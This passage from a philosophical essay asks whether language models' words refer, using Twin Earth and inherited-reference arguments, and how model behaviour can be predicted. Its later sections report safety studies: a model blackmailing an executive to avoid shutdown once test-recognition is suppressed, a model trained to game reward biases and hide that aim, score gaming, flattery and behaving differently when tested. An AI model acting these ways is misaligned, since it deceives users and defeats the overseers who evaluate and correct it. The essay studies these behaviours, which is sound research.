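2. Training text gives a model only form, which *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) glosses as marks, pixels, bytes or movements of the mouth.
3. Nothing can learn a relation from one side of it alone.

Many chatbots now also receive pictures, so the premise about form fits the models of 2020 better than today's. Opinion was divided even then. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-processing researchers surveyed agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

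Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied that meaning doesn't always require a link to something outside language. They argue that the meaning of "justice" or "prime number" lies largely in how the concept relates to other concepts, and that text is full of evidence about those relations. This may well be right about "prime number", but such relations can't give a model wide content. "Water" has the same relations to "lake", "drink" and "wet" on Earth as on Twin Earth, so these relations don't determine which liquid the word refers to.

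Externalists instead reject the assumption that training text is mere form. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare two ways the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" might come about. In one, ants crossing some sand happen to leave a trail in that shape, and they have said nothing. In the other, a logic student called Luke sends the sentence as a text message after reading a one-line article that makes the same claim. The claim is false, because Gödel proved the result. Although Luke has heard nothing else about Peano, he has said something false about Peano rather than something true about Gödel.

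Luke differs from the ants in that he got the word from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. A model trained on the same article also gets the word from people whose use goes back to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the text is more than bare form, because people have a history of using it to refer to things, and that the model does not need to know this history. They claim only to have removed one objection to the view that models' words refer. They think whether the words do refer depends on whether a model belongs to a speech community, which they leave open.

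To show that isolation doesn't prevent reference, they imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" and the sentence about Peano. Most people would presumably say that Izzy has joined our speech community and can refer to Peano. The case shows that someone can refer to Peano after seeing and touching very little. But Izzy has a human brain and evidently wants to get out, so he may have intentions that a model lacks.

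### One file of weights on two planets

If a model inherits reference from its training text, two models could match in every internal detail and still refer to different things. Suppose that engineers on Earth and Twin Earth each train a model, and use only text from before chemists had analysed the liquids in the lakes. The texts match letter for letter. The engineers also use the same program and the same random numbers. If s is the training text and r the list of random numbers, then

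weights = Train(s, r).

Neither s nor r records what the lakes contained, so the two files of weights are identical. When run with the same settings, the models share f and go through the same internal states in producing each reply. This makes them more like Putnam's twins than the robin machines were, which could have had different circuits. If words inherit their reference from the training text, "water" refers to H₂O in the Earth model's replies and to XYZ in the other model's.

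Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, use a similar case to argue against inherited meaning. They imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the syntax of English but very different meanings. If the statistical patterns in the text stayed the same, a model would plausibly learn the same weights and give the same replies. They argue that a model's output therefore responds only to patterns that usually accompany intelligibility in English, not to intelligibility itself.

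That seems correct, but it does not show that the output is meaningless. Oscar would have made the same sounds if his lakes had contained XYZ. A photocopier would copy a letter in English* exactly as it copies one in English, yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies usually have meaning. Their case shows that a model's words do not get their meaning from its weights and outputs alone, which externalists already believe.

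Matters become less clear if the engineers train a model on one planet and send a copy to the other.

| Source of the training text | Where people use the model | "Water" if training fixes reference | "Water" if use fixes reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earth | Earth | H₂O | H₂O |
| Earth | Twin Earth | H₂O | XYZ |
| Twin Earth | Earth | XYZ | H₂O |
| Twin Earth | Twin Earth | XYZ | XYZ |

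One reason to think that training determines the content of a model's sentences is that a letter about a lake in Scotland does not start to be about XYZ when someone carries it to Twin Earth. A person who moved there would gradually acquire new memories of the local liquid, but a model's weights stay the same unless somebody trains it again.

A reply often takes up a word from the question, which counts in favour of use. Someone on Twin Earth types, "Can I drink the water from my well?" and the model from Earth prints, "Yes, if you boil the water first." It would be perverse to say that the reply is about a liquid that isn't in her well. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that a model's context-sensitive words have determinate content, but even they make an exception for words that rely on a user's prompt.

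The most plausible answer is that training gives "water" its default reference and a conversation can override it. If the model prints a poem about a lake that nobody has mentioned, "water" in the poem still refers to H₂O, although readers on Twin Earth will naturally take it to refer to XYZ. Years of further training on conversations there could change the default.

The difference can matter to the model's users. Suppose the engineers had trained the model on modern text from Earth, and a student on Twin Earth asks it for a fact about chemistry. The model prints "Water consists of hydrogen and oxygen". The sentence is true if "water" has its default reference, but it will mislead the student, who takes it to be about the liquid in her glass.

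A single model may also learn from both planets. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024, first published 2021), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that what a computer system's symbol refers to depends on the history of its use and not on its part in a network's calculations. They also want an externalism without conditions that only humans are likely to meet. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Cappelen and Dever propose that a system can refer to the dominant causal source of a body of information it received in training. If seven-tenths of the training text about "water" came from Earth, the word would presumably refer to H₂O wherever the model printed it, but if the shares were equal, there would be no dominant source.

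Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that this gives the wrong result for names that many people share. If most of the training text containing "Muhammad" is about the boxer Muhammad Ali, the principle implies that a bank's chatbot telling another Muhammad his credit score is referring to the boxer. The objection counts against applying the principle to a string of letters regardless of context, but an externalist can take context into account. For example, models learn from both British and American writing, in which "robin" names different birds. In a reply about English gardens, the word's reference surely depends on how British writers have used it. If nothing in the conversation favours either bird, the reference may be indeterminate. Mandelkern and Linzen accept some indeterminacy of this kind, and add that people's words have it too, on a smaller scale.

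### Whether reference requires an intention

A model's names may still fail to refer if, as Kripke held, a speaker must intend to use a name for the same thing as the person she learned it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to her pet aardvark has no such intention, so she is not talking about the emperor when she uses it for her pet.

Mandelkern and Linzen answer that the necessary intention must be minimal. Luke intends to speak truly, and so to refer to whoever proved the result, but he refers to Peano anyway. Small children use names successfully though they can't explain what a speech community is. At most, then, a speaker needs an implicit intention to use words as her community does. Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to know whether a model can have such an intention.

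Others try to do without the intention, and Millière and Buckner report several attempts. Koch argues that a model's design can replace the intention, because engineers build models to reproduce patterns from the training data, which keeps present use in line with past use. Pepp argues that mechanical repetition is enough to pass on a name, and compares this with involuntary reference in people. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare models to libraries, whose books have meaning because people wrote them. They add that training makes a model's output sensitive to whether people could understand it.

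Koch's proposal can deal with Kripke's aardvark example. Kripke's condition is meant to separate continuing an old use of a name from starting a new one. Suppose a user types, "I have called my aardvark Napoleon. What should I feed him?" The model replies with advice about termites, but it answers a question about Waterloo by writing about the emperor. Something in the model distinguishes the two uses, whether or not it has intentions.

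Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that intentions are needed much more widely, and not only for names. Their argument has two premises:

1. A string of words has a definite meaning on an occasion only if its producer has suitable intentions and other attitudes.
2. Language models have no such attitudes.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the premise about intentions with an example. A woman called Sita sees something caught in a window, thinks it is the animal kind of bat, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes that is what she means. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If so, Sita's intention determined what "bat" meant, even though all her hearers understood it differently. Hattiangadi and Schoubye then argue more generally that any string of sounds could belong to endlessly many possible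 languages, so something about the speaker has to determine which conventions apply.

The intentions they require can be implicit. Sita only needs to have one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and to have been led to speak by the animal concept. They deny that models have anything similar, partly because a model encodes the letters "bat" as the same vector whichever meaning is relevant.

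This is true only of the initial vector. As Millière and Buckner describe, each layer revises the vector to fit the context, so "bat" in a sentence about caves soon has a different vector from "bat" in a sentence about cricket. Such a difference could play the same role as Sita's two concepts. The argument from encoding therefore fails, though this does not show that the model has an intention or that either vector is about animals.

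They also point out that the same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, and that its vectors don't record whether the data is language. This is a better argument against attributing thoughts about language to a model than against saying that its words refer, because Luke can refer to Peano without having beliefs about how names work.

Stone and Stojnić set out three claims that cannot all be true: chatbots' output is meaningful, meaningful output requires communicative intentions, and chatbots have no such intentions. They reject the second, citing slips of the tongue. Someone who means to say "tennis racket" sometimes says "tennis bat", and so produces the English word "bat" without intending to. On their account, her word is "bat" because of the entry her brain selected from its store of words and the causal history that connects this entry to the word's first use. They think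 that a model's vectors can play a similar part.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that the person who makes the slip is trying to speak English. The slip shows that a particular word need not match an intention, but not that words could have meaning if their producer never intended anything. Stone and Stojnić therefore need their positive account of words, as well as the slips, to support their conclusion.

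Another of Stone and Stojnić's arguments starts from complaints about chatbots. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It praised them, and when she asked whether it was really reading them, it printed that it was reading "every word". It also quoted lines that were not in her essay. They argue that anyone who calls this output false, as any critic would, accepts that it has a meaning.

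Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say we only pretend that a chatbot's sentence has a meaning. If an ant's trail happened to spell out Sita's sentence, we would read it automatically, while knowing that the ant had said nothing. They call the result "ersatz" meaning, and they allow that people can gain knowledge by attributing it to chatbots. But the comparison with the ant is weak. The trail resembles English by accident, whereas a chatbot prints English sentences because people wrote English sentences. The idea that words inherit their reference seems the better explanation, at least for ordinary names and words like "water".

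The two views also differ about the model that travelled to Twin Earth. If meaning is only what readers pretend is there, "water" in the poem about the lake has only an ersatz meaning, which involves XYZ when people read it on Twin Earth.

### Whether the model means anything by its words

Inherited reference cannot explain new names, because nothing in the training text connects them to their objects. Lederman and Mahowald point out that chatbots appear to name things that no one has named before, including parts of a picture that the chatbot has just made out of typed characters.

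They suggest that we may credit a model with the intention to name something if doing so is the most manageable way to explain its behaviour. This view is close to Dennett's intentional stance and has the same difficulty with the lookup-table machine. Pepp proposes, more modestly, that a model might have a basic ability to keep a particular object in mind without having full beliefs and intentions.

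Stone and Stojnić doubt that current chatbots have communicative intentions. When engineers use people's preferences to train a model, they optimise it for scores that depend on the text it produces in a given conversation. These scores need not be consistently higher for texts that convey one particular proposition. Answers containing the word "Yes" might score higher, for example, so that a user who asks whether P or Q is right, and suggests P, receives either "Yes, it's P" or "Yes, it's Q". A speaker with a communicative intention also aims to change what the hearer thinks, partly through the hearer's recognising that intention, and nothing in the training obviously corresponds to this.

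The argument is suggestive, but we cannot learn everything about what a model does from how engineers trained it. Millière and Buckner warn against inferring that a model merely predicts tokens because it was trained to predict them. The same reasoning would imply that people cannot intend to tell the truth, because natural selection never favoured truthfulness as such. To find out whether a model has something like an intention, researchers would have to examine the trained model.

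Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue in *Going Whole Hog* that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent, a much stronger conclusion than that of their earlier book. They start from an everyday observation, such as that ChatGPT answered a question about the capital of France. They infer that it must have understood the question, so it must have known what the words meant, and so it must have had beliefs. They derive other attitudes in the same way.

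Cappelen and Dever also reverse the usual argument about grounding. They argue that ChatGPT can obviously talk about Paris, so it must meet whatever condition is correct for doing so, whereas sceptics propose a condition first and deny that ChatGPT meets it. We were sure that people could talk about Paris long before anybody had a theory of reference, and Cappelen and Dever think we should treat ChatGPT the same way. They give no weight to reactions to the octopus or to Searle's room, because these are responses to strange stories, while people have had billions of real conversations with chatbots.

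Cappelen and Dever give too much weight to the number of conversations. It matters more whether those conversations would have gone differently if the chatbots had no beliefs. Weizenbaum's secretary wanted privacy with a program that looked for key words, so the impression that a machine understands is not a reliable sign that it does. Modern chatbots do far more than that program, and their abilities are evidence of something, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account of ersatz meaning predicts the same conversations.

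Observation is also a poor guide to which content a reply has. People on Twin Earth who used the model from Earth would say they had observed it talking about the liquid in their own lakes. If training gives "water" its default reference, they would often be wrong, and talking with the model could never reveal the mistake.

Stone and Stojnić object that Cappelen and Dever never explain what communicative intentions would be if ChatGPT had them. This omission seems to be the main weakness of *Going Whole Hog*. One can reasonably say that ChatGPT answered a question, in the sense that a train timetable answers one, without inferring that it understands, knows or believes anything.

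### Whether the model has thoughts

The strongest objection to attributing beliefs to a model used to be that it had no contact with the world. Murray Shanahan argued that a system has beliefs about the world only if it can update its beliefs in response to evidence from the world. Cappelen and Dever reply with a conversation about a bag of 1,000 marbles, of which 999 are large and red and one is small and blue. ChatGPT first gives a probability of 99.9 per cent that a marble drawn at random is red. When the user adds that the marble is small, ChatGPT revises the probability to zero.

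Cappelen and Dever argue that the user's messages are evidence, since being told something is an ordinary way of learning it. Text stands between a model and the world, just as eyes and ears stand between us and the world. Cappelen and Dever are right that evidence can come through text. The exchange about the marbles is weaker evidence that the model has beliefs, because it is only another sample of f, and many different mechanisms could produce it.

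Millière and Buckner explain that philosophers who want evidence about the mechanism usually count an internal state as a representation only if it carries information about what it represents and the system uses that information. Researchers can test both conditions. For example, a sentence that begins "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are", even though the nearest noun is singular. A researcher trains a simple program, called a probe, to detect from the model's vectors whether the subject is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the vectors carry that information. She then removes only that information from the vectors. If the model starts to get its verbs wrong, it was using the information.

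A representation must also be able to be mistaken. Suppose the subject is singular but the model gives a plural verb. The researcher checks whether the probe classifies the vector as plural. If it does, and changing the vector to singular makes the model give a singular verb, she has evidence that the model had misrepresented the subject. Calling the vector mistaken, rather than merely unusual, still requires an account of what it is supposed to indicate. Many philosophers base that account on a history of selection, as Dretske and Millikan do for animals, and a model's training is also a history of selection.

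Experiments of this kind support the view that models represent grammar, but they don't settle whether models also represent things in the world, such as lakes and cities. Patrick Butlin doubts that training a model to predict the next token could give its states the function of carrying information about such things, since this training rewards only correct predictions about text. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière reply that later stages of training can give states this function.

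Their reply is plausible where people rank answers by whether they are true. A state that tracks which city is the capital of Spain would help a model's answers rank highly, so training could preserve it. But people also tend to reward flattery. Stone and Stojnić cite evidence that chatbots often abandon correct answers when users challenge them, and that raters often prefer a convincing reply that supports a user's mistake. Training on such rankings may favour states that track what people like to hear. Dretske's account of the bird and the fly faced a similar difficulty.

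Probes could settle some of this. If researchers altered a state linked to "Madrid", and the model's answers about distances, rivers and train journeys all changed as they would for another city, that would be good evidence that the state does more than link words to other words. It would support the claim that the model has something like thoughts about places, but not that it intends to tell anybody about them.

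But probes would give the same results for the identical files from Earth and Twin Earth. The same state would become active at the word "water", and altering it would have the same effects on both planets. To find out whether the state was about H₂O or XYZ, an engineer would have to know where the training text came from and who was using the model.

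## Predicting what language models will do

A model's input-output function f would be enough to predict what it will print, whatever its words are about. An engineer can compute any value of f by running the model, but she can run it only finitely many times and does not know which conversations users will have. To predict the model's outputs on inputs she has not tested, she needs a hypothesis about how it behaves on them.

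Samples are especially poor guides to rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 100,000. The probability that 10,000 test conversations contain no example is

0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90.

Yet if users then have 100 million conversations, about 1,000 will contain such advice. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to estimate such risks from a small set of test queries. Researchers estimate how likely each query is to produce the behaviour, then extrapolate from the riskiest queries in the set to the riskiest among billions. This works only if the set captures the extreme cases well enough and future queries resemble past ones.

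An observer can predict what a language model will do from statistics of its past behaviour, from its internal states, or from beliefs and aims that she ascribes to it. Ordinary users have little access to statistics or internal states, so they tend to rely on what they would expect of a person who gave the same answers.

### How people generalise from a model's answers

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied these expectations. People in their survey estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements across 79 tasks, in subjects from law to logic puzzles. They trained a small language model to predict when people would revise their estimates, and used it to work out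 what people would expect of eight larger models.

Their score for each expectation is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not, b is the person's confidence that it will, and α is the weight given to wrong answers. A high α represents someone who uses the model only when nearly certain that it is right. For a person who needs 50% confidence, GPT-4 had the highest average score of the eight models, 0.569, and a much smaller model called Alpaca had the lowest, 0.466. For a person who needs 99%, the order reversed: Alpaca scored 0.392 and GPT-4 0.379. That gap is small, and it rests on estimated expectations, so the reversal is only modest evidence that better models mislead cautious users.

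For example, one model might be able to do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who sees the second model solve a hard multivariable problem may trust it with arithmetic and both kinds of calculus. If she asks it equal numbers of each, it gets a third of her questions wrong, whereas the weaker model makes no mistakes because she gives it only arithmetic.

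These models date from 2023 or earlier, and people may since have learned what to expect. But *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) also reports that people in a laboratory experiment predicted other people's choices substantially better than an AI system's. We would expect this if people predict by simulation, which works only when the other mind is enough like their own. Asking the model for a forecast is not a reliable alternative. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models were overconfident about which tasks they could solve, and remained so after repeated failures, though some became much less overconfident.

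### Statistics of past behaviour

Developers have far more data than users do. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series for *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. To forecast how a new model would behave, they cut off old conversations after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader counted how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, they used the same grader on its real conversations.

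Like the observer who experiments on a copy of the automaton, they need no view about what the model believes. The old conversations show how likely users are to type one thing rather than another, which f does not specify.

When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction of the change right 84% of the time. In the categories where the simulation could be compared with a standard set of difficult prompts, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the prompts. Across 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

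The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour may be much more common than others in every model. A forecast that nothing would change might also do well. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than that forecast in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average. Among the 11 categories whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate in 8.

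The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the standard used to score a model. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as how the model's tools behaved. If the environments had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Even an exact copy of a model can therefore predict its behaviour poorly when the copy is run in a different environment.

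### Tests that a model can recognise

Old conversations contain few examples of the situations that worry developers most, so developers construct artificial ones. A model may recognise signs that a situation is artificial and respond to them. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run.

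A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose these figures are the share of tests that a model recognises, that it never misbehaves in those tests, and that it misbehaves 10% of the time in the rest. The measured rate of misbehaviour is then

0.98 × 10% = 9.8% before the training, and
0.794 × 10% ≈ 7.9% after it.

Training would seem to have removed about a fifth of the misbehaviour, although the model would treat real users no better than before. The tests sample f on a different group of input histories from the one the developer wants to know about.

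A test can also overstate how badly a model will behave outside it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave badly in a test because it detects that its actions are simulated and will have no consequences.

However, a model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five showed a gap in compliance of more than 1%, and another in which stated awareness had little effect on what models did. A rise from 2% to 20.6% therefore weakens the inference from tests but does not show that any particular test result is wrong.

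Developers often measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model states that it is being tested. This can miss a great deal because, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges, a model may be aware of a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes probes that distinguished test prompts from real ones using the internal vectors of all six models examined. Given one prompt of each kind, the best probe for each model would pick out the test more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But a model can carry this information without using it, and *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that detecting a test and behaving differently in it can diverge substantially.

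Williams and colleagues used real conversations, which avo
ids most of the cues that a model is being tested, and found rates of evaluation awareness close to those in ordinary use. But the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that many risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that developers probably do not yet give to models. A model could reasonably suspect that any such task was a test, however realistic the details.

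### Inspecting internal states

If a model's behaviour depends on whether it treats a situation as a test, researchers can try to find and alter the states responsible. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a method for this called the Jacobian lens. They measure how a small change to the vector at one layer affects the vector from which the model computes its next token, and average the effect over 1,000 texts:

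J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer).

If we multiply an internal vector by J and decode the result the way the model decodes its final vector, we get a ranked list of words. The vector generally disposes the model to produce these words, at that point or later, even if the model is not about to produce them in the current conversation.

Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" ranked highly in the middle layers, though it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the part of the vector linked to "spider" with the part linked to "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, a similar replacement produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

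A researcher can expect the answer 6 only if she knows how many legs ants have. She interprets the internal state as having to do with ants and then thinks about ants, much as Ben worked out Maria's conclusion by thinking about buses. Inspecting the state and ascribing content to it work together here, so inspection does not always replace ascription.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" ranked highly as the model processed the emails, and the model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. The researchers then removed the parts of its vectors linked to such words. Statements that the scenario was a test fell from 71% of runs to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%).

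From the statistics alone, with no blackmail in 180 runs, an observer could be about 95% confident that the rate in that scenario was below 1.7%, but she would have had no reason to think that recognising the test was lowering it. The 7% figure, however, comes from an altered model, which has a different f. It suggests that the original might blackmail if it did not take the situation for a test, but it does not measure how often the original would do so. Even the altered model usually declined, and gave ethical reasons.

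Gurnee and colleagues also examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the programs that score replies, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this aim. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens even when the prompt was "What is 17 times 23?" They never appeared in a comparison model without the hidden aim. An observer could not detect that aim from an ordinary reply to the sum. However, Gurnee and colleagues already knew the model's aim, and so knew which words to look for, and an auditor without that knowledge would have a harder task.

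The lens also misses some processing. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model read a Spanish passage, it named the language as French but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. They warn that misbehaviour a model has practised enough might also bypass the states their method reveals.

### Ascribing a degree of belief

Someone who takes Dennett's intentional stance predicts a system's behaviour from the beliefs and desires it ought to have. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) turned part of this idea into a statistical test. An observer infers a single number, z, from a model's answers and interprets it as the model's degree of belief. Smolin and Wilder tested whether z could predict the model's answers to other questions.

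One of their settings is screening for kidney disease. Different prompts ask the model how likely a patient is to have the disease, whether to screen the patient if the probability is at least t, and whether to accept a bet that gains r points if the patient has it and loses one point otherwise. An agent that maximises its average winnings should accept the bet whenever its degree of belief is above

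t = 1/(r + 1).

A bet that gains nine points is therefore equivalent to a threshold of 10%. When predicting answers to a new type of question, Smolin and Wilder use a formula that, leaving out a constant for general bias, is

logit P = β(logit z − logit t),

where P is the probability that the model says yes, logit p is ln(p/(1 − p)), and β measures how sharply its answers change around the threshold. If z is 0.15 and β is 3, both invented figures, the formula gives these predictions:

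| Threshold for screening | Points gained in the equivalent bet | Probability that the model says yes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 19 | 0.97 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.26 |
| 33.3% | 2 | 0.04 |

The researchers tested nine models on 500 patients, 500 positions in Werewolf (a party game about identifying a secret enemy) and 500 social science experiments whose results the models had to forecast. Each case came with 16 questions. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable. Adding a second number or allowing a more flexible formula made no detectable difference.

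The best evidence for the belief interpretation comes from predictions about new kinds of question. The researchers fitted the formula to two of the settings and two ways of framing a decision, then tested it on the setting and framing they had left out. Its predictions for the most capable models stayed accurate. A record of how often a model accepts bets about kidneys is not enough to predict how it will vote in a game of Werewolf, but it helps to assume that the model acts on a degree of belief, once the observer has seen a few of its answers about the game.

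Even so, z summarises outputs. A lookup-table machine with consistent entries would fit the formula as well as a thinker would, so the result does not show that a model has beliefs. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their findings and still deny that models have beliefs. They also tested only single yes-or-no decisions, which are a small part of what people use models for.

### Reasons that models give

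A model's own explanation of an answer often ascribes a reason or an aim to it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether such explanations help with prediction. A model answered a question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer to a slightly different case, with and without seeing the explanation. The measure of success was

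gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If an explanation raises prediction accuracy from 70% to 80%, it achieves a third of the possible improvement. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, explanations achieved between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement. Explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer helped less, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that a model's explanation contains some information about its decision-making that an outsider cannot get from the answer.

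Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, although anyone who had ascribed that principle to it would have predicted that it wouldn't.

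These questions each have two possible answers and describe cases by a fixed set of features. On open-ended prompts that had produced mistakes or unusual behaviour, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that two models' explanations did not help predictors. Training the models to explain themselves helped weak predictors but made strong ones worse, because the explanations became specific and confident even though they were often wrong.

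### When ascriptions help and when they mislead

An ascribed aim can be useful because it connects replies that have little else in common. The model that tried to get high scores from its scoring programs added chocolate to recipes and also recommended bottled water. Someone who had seen only its recipes would have no reason to expect the water, but someone who knew its aim, and which biases it believed the programs had, could expect both. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) agrees that treating models as rational agents often helps in practice, but says that their beliefs are far less stable than those of people or animals and depend much more on context.

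Smolin and Wilder found signs of this instability. They had two models reason about each case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. An observer who asks what "the model" believes may therefore get an answer that holds only for one conversation.

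Role-playing is another reason for caution. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares a model in a test of scheming to an actor whose character locks up dissidents and betrays friends. The performance doesn't reveal what the actor wants or how the actor will behave outside the play. The comparison is a fair warning about the blackmail experiment. But a developer who gives a model control of an email account needs to know whether the model will start the same performance there, and calling it a performance doesn't help predict that.

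Assuming that beliefs and abilities go together in a model as they do in a person seems to mislead people most. The user who trusted a model with simple calculus because it had solved a hard problem made this mistake. Smolin and Wilder avoided it by measuring how consistent each model's answers were with one another. An ascription is worth relying on if someone has tested it this way, and much less so otherwise.

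### Whether any prediction needed wide content

Given the same prompts, the identical models from Earth and Twin Earth would have the same z and the same Jacobian lens readings. None of the successful predictions of what a model would print required knowing which planet's liquid its words were about.

Some of the studies, however, involved predicting more than printed words. The people surveyed by Vafa and colleagues predicted whether answers would be correct, and one of the 20 categories used by Williams and colleagues was deceiving the user about tools. As with the two robin machines, an observer who can predict a reply may still be unable to judge whether it will be correct without knowing what it is about. Wide content helps to define the outcome in such cases, even if it adds nothing to a forecast of the words. No study here varied a model's surroundings while keeping its weights and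 prompts the same, so none directly tested how much difference wide content makes in practice.
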